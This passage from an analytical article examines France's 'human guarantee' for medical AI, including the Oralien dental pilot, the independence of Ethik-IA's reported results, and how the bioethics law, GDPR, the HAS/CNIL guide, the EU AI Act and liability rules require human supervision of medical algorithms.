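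In 2025, Gruson conflated these two questions when he said that the programme had proved its validity both for oral health and as a model for regulating AI. The evidence for the oral health claim is weak because there was no comparison group, and he gave no figures to support the claim about regulation.

Since 1 January 2025, new care home residents must have a dental examination on entry, according to ARS Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the regional health agency. If carers made an Oralien scan in the same week, the college could compare the software's answer with what the dentist found and detect problems that do not show on the video.

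### The hospital project and the other pilots

The college planned for the Saint-Joseph hospital would test the user side. It was still at the planning stage when Gruson presented it in October 2022, so he had no results to report.

The radiologists' check on the hospital's night-time X-rays could give such a college much better data than a random sample would. If the radiologists recorded every missed fracture and every false alarm, the hospital would know the software's error rate on all the X-rays they checked, and the college could spend its time working out why the errors happened.

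Gruson counted eleven pilots in October 2022, in fields that included radiology, laboratory medicine and pharmacy. Le Quotidien du Médecin gave the same number in February 2023 and mentioned drug-safety monitoring and dental health. The idea appealed to people well beyond dentistry, but the count leaves unclear how many of the eleven had reviewed any files. Gruson described completed rounds and a correction only for Oralien.

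### A label and a standard

On 1 February 2023, Ethik-IA and AP-HP, the Paris public hospital group, launched a label for compliance with the human guarantee. Le Quotidien du Médecin's headline called it the first in Europe. A hospital choosing between two programs for reading X-rays could use such a label to see which maker had organised human supervision. Because a maker with a well-run college can still sell a mediocre program, the hospital would also have to find out how accurate each one was.

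The label's founders were preparing companies for a requirement before the European Union had finished the AI Act, so they could not know the requirement's final wording. Preparing early helps companies that need years to develop a product, but an early label can go out of date if the rules change.

Gruson had also announced in October 2022 that AFNOR, the French standards body, would turn the college's method into a standard. He presented this as further recognition, alongside a study by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that cited Oralien. A standard could do more for the method than the label because it could specify details that Gruson's descriptions leave open, such as how many files a college must read and how many errors oblige the maker to act. Other organisations could then run colleges without Ethik-IA, and their results would be comparable.

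### Who reports the results

Ethik-IA campaigned for the human guarantee, designed the college, helped set up the pilots and then helped launch a compliance label. It has an interest in the method's success, and most of what is known about the pilots comes from its founder.

Gruson signed his 2022 article as both co-founder of Ethik-IA and director of the health programme at Luminess. He wrote that Luminess would not only digitise medical records but also help university hospitals choose AI projects, find funding for them and put "positive" ethical regulation into practice. His employer therefore stood to gain if hospitals adopted the approach Ethik-IA was promoting.

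By October 2025 he was working for La Poste Santé et Autonomie, the health business of the French postal group, and he told the UFSBD's conference about Oralien in that role. The company had become a partner of the UFSBD about a year earlier. The two have since released a film on dental prevention, according to a UFSBD press release (2025).

The reassuring results may still be right. People who invent a method usually run the first trials, because nobody else knows how to or wants to. Gruson's defenders can also point out that outside professionals review the files, not Gruson himself, and that his general design gives patient representatives seats on the college.

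That is a good answer to the suspicion that Ethik-IA decides which of the software's answers are correct. It is less convincing for Oralien, because the UFSBD runs the trial, wrote the criteria by which the software assesses a scan and appoints the dentists who review the results. If the criteria set too high a threshold for sending someone with swollen gums to a dentist, reviewers who learned the same criteria would agree with the software, and the college would record a success. In his accounts of the Oralien reviews, Gruson mentions dentists and the maker but no patient representatives, who might have asked why a resident with bleeding gums had not seen a dentist.

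The organisers also decide whether to publish the outside reviewers' findings, and so far the public has heard about one correction and a favourable overall impression. A university dental school with no part in Oralien could draw the sample of files, appoint some of the reviewers and publish the results. Even without such a school, the UFSBD could release the number of disagreements in each round with little extra work, because its reviewers already record their findings on a common grid.

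## What French and European rules require

Several French and European rules require people to supervise medical algorithms, but none requires a hospital to set up a human guarantee college. The French authorities interpret these rules as stricter than Gruson's principle. Gruson has presented many official texts as recognition of Ethik-IA's work, which is accurate for some and doubtful for others.

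### From the ethics committee to Article 17

The CCNE was the first official body to adopt the human guarantee. In opinion 129, published in September 2018, it proposed that the law guarantee human supervision of every use of digital technology in health care. Patients would also be able to reach a person who could give them information about their care. Gruson had co-led the working group behind the opinion's section on AI, so the opinion is not independent support for his idea. Its wording was also broader than his, since he wanted supervision only at critical points.

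Parliament followed with Article 17 of the bioethics law of 2 August 2021, which creates three main duties that Gruson quoted in his 2022 article. A doctor who uses an algorithm, for example to read a retinal photograph, must make sure that the patient knows about its use and, where relevant, the result. The other professionals involved must also know that the algorithm is being used and have access to the patient's data and the results. The algorithm's designer must make sure that users can get an explanation of how it works.

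Gruson acknowledged that Article 17 does not contain the words *garantie humaine*, which appear in the bill's explanatory statement and impact study. He considered it normal for a law to contain the practical duties and leave the ethical principle to the accompanying documents. But he also wrote that the article obliges all users and designers to supervise AI in real use, with traceability under the control of HAS and the CNIL, the data protection authority. None of the article's three duties requires anyone to check a result, so a doctor could tell the patient about the retinal algorithm, open the file and accept a wrong answer without breaching it.

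The government's original bill was closer to Gruson's reading. It required a health professional to take part in adapting the algorithm's settings to a patient, and it required a record of what the algorithm had done. Parliament dropped both requirements. In the final article, HAS and the CNIL only advise the health minister on an order that will define the devices concerned and how professionals may use them. Officials were still drafting the implementing texts in February 2026, according to *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide by HAS and the CNIL.

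Article 17 also covers only medical devices trained on large data sets. Most of the generative AI that hospitals use, such as software that writes up a consultation, does not count as a medical device. HAS (2026) nonetheless tells patients that professionals must inform them of any use of AI tools in their care. For software outside Article 17, that duty has to come from other rules, such as the European data protection regulation (GDPR), which requires a hospital to tell patients how it uses their data.

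The authorities ask for less on consent than some readers of the five keys might expect. Renner and colleagues advise against seeking specific consent for AI in routine care, because consent is complicated to obtain and the relationship between patients and professionals is unequal. They consider honest information and a right to object sufficient in most situations. They propose a general notice for all patients, a sentence in the medical report for those whose care involved AI, and a full explanation beforehand when the risk is high. Patients would read the sentence in the report only after the algorithm had been used, whereas Ethik-IA wanted them to know in advance. A general notice, such as a waiting-room poster, only partly makes up for this, because it does not identify which algorithm will analyse a particular patient's photograph.

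### Recognition without legal force

The clearest borrowing from Ethik-IA is in the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, published on 28 June 2021. The WHO uses the English term "human warranty" and defines it almost exactly as Gruson does, so he is right to claim the idea as Ethik-IA's. The guidance does not bind hospitals or governments.

The CCNE returned to the subject in opinion 141, issued with France's digital ethics committee in January 2023, and called for human control throughout a patient's care. The Conseil d'État's 2022 study of AI in public administration lists human primacy among the principles for trustworthy public AI. Gruson cites the study because it mentions the dental programme Oralien. The mention made Oralien better known, but it is not evidence that the dentists' reviews work.

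The think tank Terra Nova called in 2024 for more colleges and for public money to support them. Its proposals are those of Heard and Gruson's report, so they are not independent support for the colleges. HAS asked France Assos Santé, the national federation of patient associations, to suggest experts for the joint guide. Those experts took part as individuals, so their involvement does not commit the federation to any method of supervision, including the college.

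### What HAS asks of makers and hospitals

In 2018 Gruson suggested HAS as the outside supervisor. HAS's first relevant tool was a self-assessment grid, published in October 2020, for manufacturers seeking reimbursement for AI devices. According to Gruson, the grid includes the human guarantee. Manufacturers therefore have to think about supervision before they ask for public money, but they describe it themselves and have the most to gain from the description. Renner and colleagues also note that most AI systems used in care fall outside HAS's evaluations, which exist to inform reimbursement decisions.

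HAS has more influence over hospitals because it certifies them. Since September 2025, its certification has included two criteria on AI. The joint guide with the CNIL is meant to help hospitals meet them. The two authorities consulted on the draft from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), and published the final version on 27 November.

Teston (2026), in Buzz-esanté's *IA en santé*, reports that the final guide has eleven sheets, ranging from governance to the retirement of a system, and creates no new obligations. It restates existing duties and adds recommendations. According to Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, the rules it brings together mean that a doctor in private practice must check a tool's CE mark, train in its use and validate every decision made with its help. CNIL's *IA en contexte de soins*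 describes the intended readers as health professionals and organisations, so the guide addresses human oversight by users rather than designers.

The February draft details how the authorities think supervision should work. Its chapter on human oversight does not mention colleges. For large hospitals, it recommends an AI committee of clinicians, lawyers, engineers, security specialists and patient representatives. This committee would choose projects and monitor the performance of systems in use, whereas Gruson's college reads patients' files. The draft does, however, assign most of the college's tasks to someone.

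| Task of the college | Closest recommendation in the draft guide |
|---|---|
| Re-examine a sample of past cases | Regular quality audits, especially of cases the algorithm missed |
| Start from adverse events | Regular analysis of incidents, with a box for AI on the hospital's incident form |
| Give patients a voice | Seats for patient representatives on the AI committee |
| Get the maker to correct faults | Contract terms on how quickly the maker must resolve incidents |
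| Identify training needs | Exercises in which staff look for deliberate errors by the system |

The draft improves on the college as Gruson describes it in two ways. Auditing missed cases avoids the weakness of small random samples. The exercises with deliberate errors resemble the experiments on doctors and radiologists, and a hospital could use them to measure how often its own staff accept a wrong answer. The college still has the advantage of blinding, since the draft warns of automation bias but does not call for auditors to work without seeing the algorithm's output.

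A hospital could meet many of these recommendations by setting up a college under its AI committee. It could also meet them through the morbidity and mortality reviews it already holds, in which doctors discuss deaths and complications. The draft suggests using these reviews for incidents that involve AI. A small clinic would probably prefer the reviews, because they don't require a new panel.

Neither approach works well for every tool. HAS and the CNIL advise against letting anyone who was absent from a consultation, such as a medical secretary, validate an AI-written report of it, because that person cannot recognise an invented statement. A college has the same difficulty months later. Its reviewers can look at a retinal photograph again, but they can't check whether a patient mentioned chest pain unless the hospital has kept a recording.

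### How many results a person must check

HAS and the CNIL leave much less room than Gruson does for results that nobody reviews, because of Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to every sector. It prohibits decisions that rest entirely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It allows exceptions when the person explicitly consents, when a contract makes the decision necessary, or when a law authorises it.

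Renner and colleagues conclude that these exceptions do not currently help in health care. No French or European law expressly authorises automated decisions about treatment, and consent is generally unsuitable. The professional caring for the patient must therefore supervise every care decision that involves AI. For decisions with a large effect, such as those leading to an invasive procedure, the draft recommends that people review every result. It reserves lighter, targeted supervision for non-clinical uses.

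This matters most for screening. A hospital might want ophthalmologists to look only at the retinal photographs that the algorithm flags, while a college checks a sample of the rest. The draft treats this as apparently unlawful, however accurate the algorithm is. The random check of 25% of injury images that Gruson planned in Ajaccio would be acceptable only in addition to the treating doctor's own review.

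Oralien may face the same problem if its dentists look only at the scans that raise an alert. The programme's defenders could answer that a recommendation to a care home is not a medical decision and that the nurses can still call a dentist. But the nurses cannot easily correct a recommendation about an infection they have not seen.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company's calculation of a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a bank relies heavily on the score to accept or refuse a customer. HAS and the CNIL conclude from this ruling that human intervention has to go beyond simple validation. A hospital might therefore be in breach of the GDPR even if a doctor signs every report, when that doctor approves whatever the retinal algorithm proposes.

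A hospital that reviews every result may formally comply with the rules and still miss many errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A college that also recorded the treating doctors' decisions could show the hospital how often they accept the algorithm's errors. The official texts don't mention this use of the college.

HAS and the CNIL do not consider the present prohibition final. They accept that good algorithms could make large-scale screening possible without a professional reading every result, and they want a democratic debate on whether to allow it. They would first want, among other things, limits on false negatives and false positives, quality control that tracks both over time, and the opinions of doctors and patient representatives. These conditions are stricter than the college's, since Gruson has set no error limits for it.

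The draft also lists as open questions who should supervise an algorithm, what qualifications they need, when they should do it and what share of cases they should review. HAS and the CNIL acknowledge that no standard exists and want each hospital to adapt supervision to its own organisation. This fairly describes a young field, but it confirms the complaint that "human guarantee" is too vague to guide a hospital. The complaint applies equally to "human oversight" in the European texts.

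### The AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the maker, and the deployer, which is the hospital or doctor using the system. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the product or specifies measures for the deployer to apply.

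For the retinal algorithm, this might mean showing where on the photograph it found damage, warning when an image is too blurred and letting the doctor overrule the result. Article 14 does not require a panel to re-read old photographs.

The hospital's duties are in Article 26, which was Article 29 in the 2021 draft. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right skills, training and authority, and monitor the system. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for a college that meets every six months, since the hospital could delete the logs before reviewers ask for them. HAS and the CNIL recommend keeping the algorithm's results in the patient's medical record for as long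 as the record itself is kept, which would solve most of the problem.

These duties do not apply to every medical algorithm. Renner and colleagues explain that a medical device is generally high-risk only if an independent body has to assess it before sale. That excludes most class I devices, including Oralien's software while it remains in that class. Article 14 would therefore probably not apply to this software, which is supervised by the only college known to have led to a correction.

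The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies its high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027, a year later than to most other high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this date to as late as August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A hospital planning purchases should check which date is in force, and could meanwhile write the oversight measures into its contracts.

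Gruson wrote in 2022 that Article 14 introduced the principle of the human guarantee and contained the two main elements of Article 17 and of Ethik-IA's methods: information for users and human supervision. But the information in Article 14 is for the person overseeing the system, while Article 17 also protects the patient. The AI Act requires deployers to inform people about some high-risk systems, but HAS and the CNIL note that this duty does not cover medical devices. French patients therefore still depend on Article 17 to learn about the retinal algorithm.

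The claim of influence is also hard to support, because European institutions had long been working on human oversight. The 1995 data protection directive already limited fully automated decisions. In February 2017, almost a year before Ethik-IA's public launch, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics under which a human surgeon would always plan the treatment initially and make the final decision to carry it out. In April 2019, the Commission's expert group on AI put "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements. The White Paper of February 2020, which Gruson also counts as recognition, built on those requirements.

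Ethik-IA may have contributed to the European debate, since it was active before the expert group reported. But the similarity between the texts is poor evidence that it did, because lawmakers who had never heard of Ethik-IA could have written Article 14 from these earlier documents. The WHO's use of "human warranty" is much better evidence of influence, because both the term and its definition are distinctive.

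### Fines and liability

In 2022 Gruson expected fines of up to 4% of turnover and a presumption of liability. The 4% figure matches the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, but the final text caps fines for breaches of the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The GDPR does allow fines of up to 4%, including for unlawful automated decisions. A private clinic that let an algorithm decide alone could therefore risk the higher percentage under the GDPR rather than Article 14 of the AI Act.

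In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims prove that a fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. France has no special liability regime for doctors who use AI. Renner and colleagues state that ordinary liability rules apply, so professionals answer for how they use a system and how much autonomy they give it.

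The human guarantee therefore gives patients someone who is clearly responsible, but a doctor who has to validate hundreds of results a day may be blamed for an error that the maker could have prevented. HAS and the CNIL advise professionals to check that their insurance covers AI. They also suggest considering compensation for screening errors without proof of fault, through ONIAM, the French public fund for medical accidents. Gruson had favoured a no-fault scheme in 2018, but at European level.

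The new product liability directive does more for patients harmed by a defective algorithm. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect exists if the patient shows that it is likely. This presumption is narrower than a general presumption of liability, and the maker can rebut it.

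The directive also deals with most of the gap Gruson identified in 2018, when he feared that the producer of an algorithm that keeps learning could call a later risk unforeseeable. A maker that keeps control of its software after sale, for example through updates, can no longer escape liability just because the defect appeared later. If it argues that nobody could have discovered the defect, the court considers what experts knew during the whole period of control. A college's records could then become evidence, because a maker whose own reviewers had reported missed cases of retinopathy would find that argument very hard to make.
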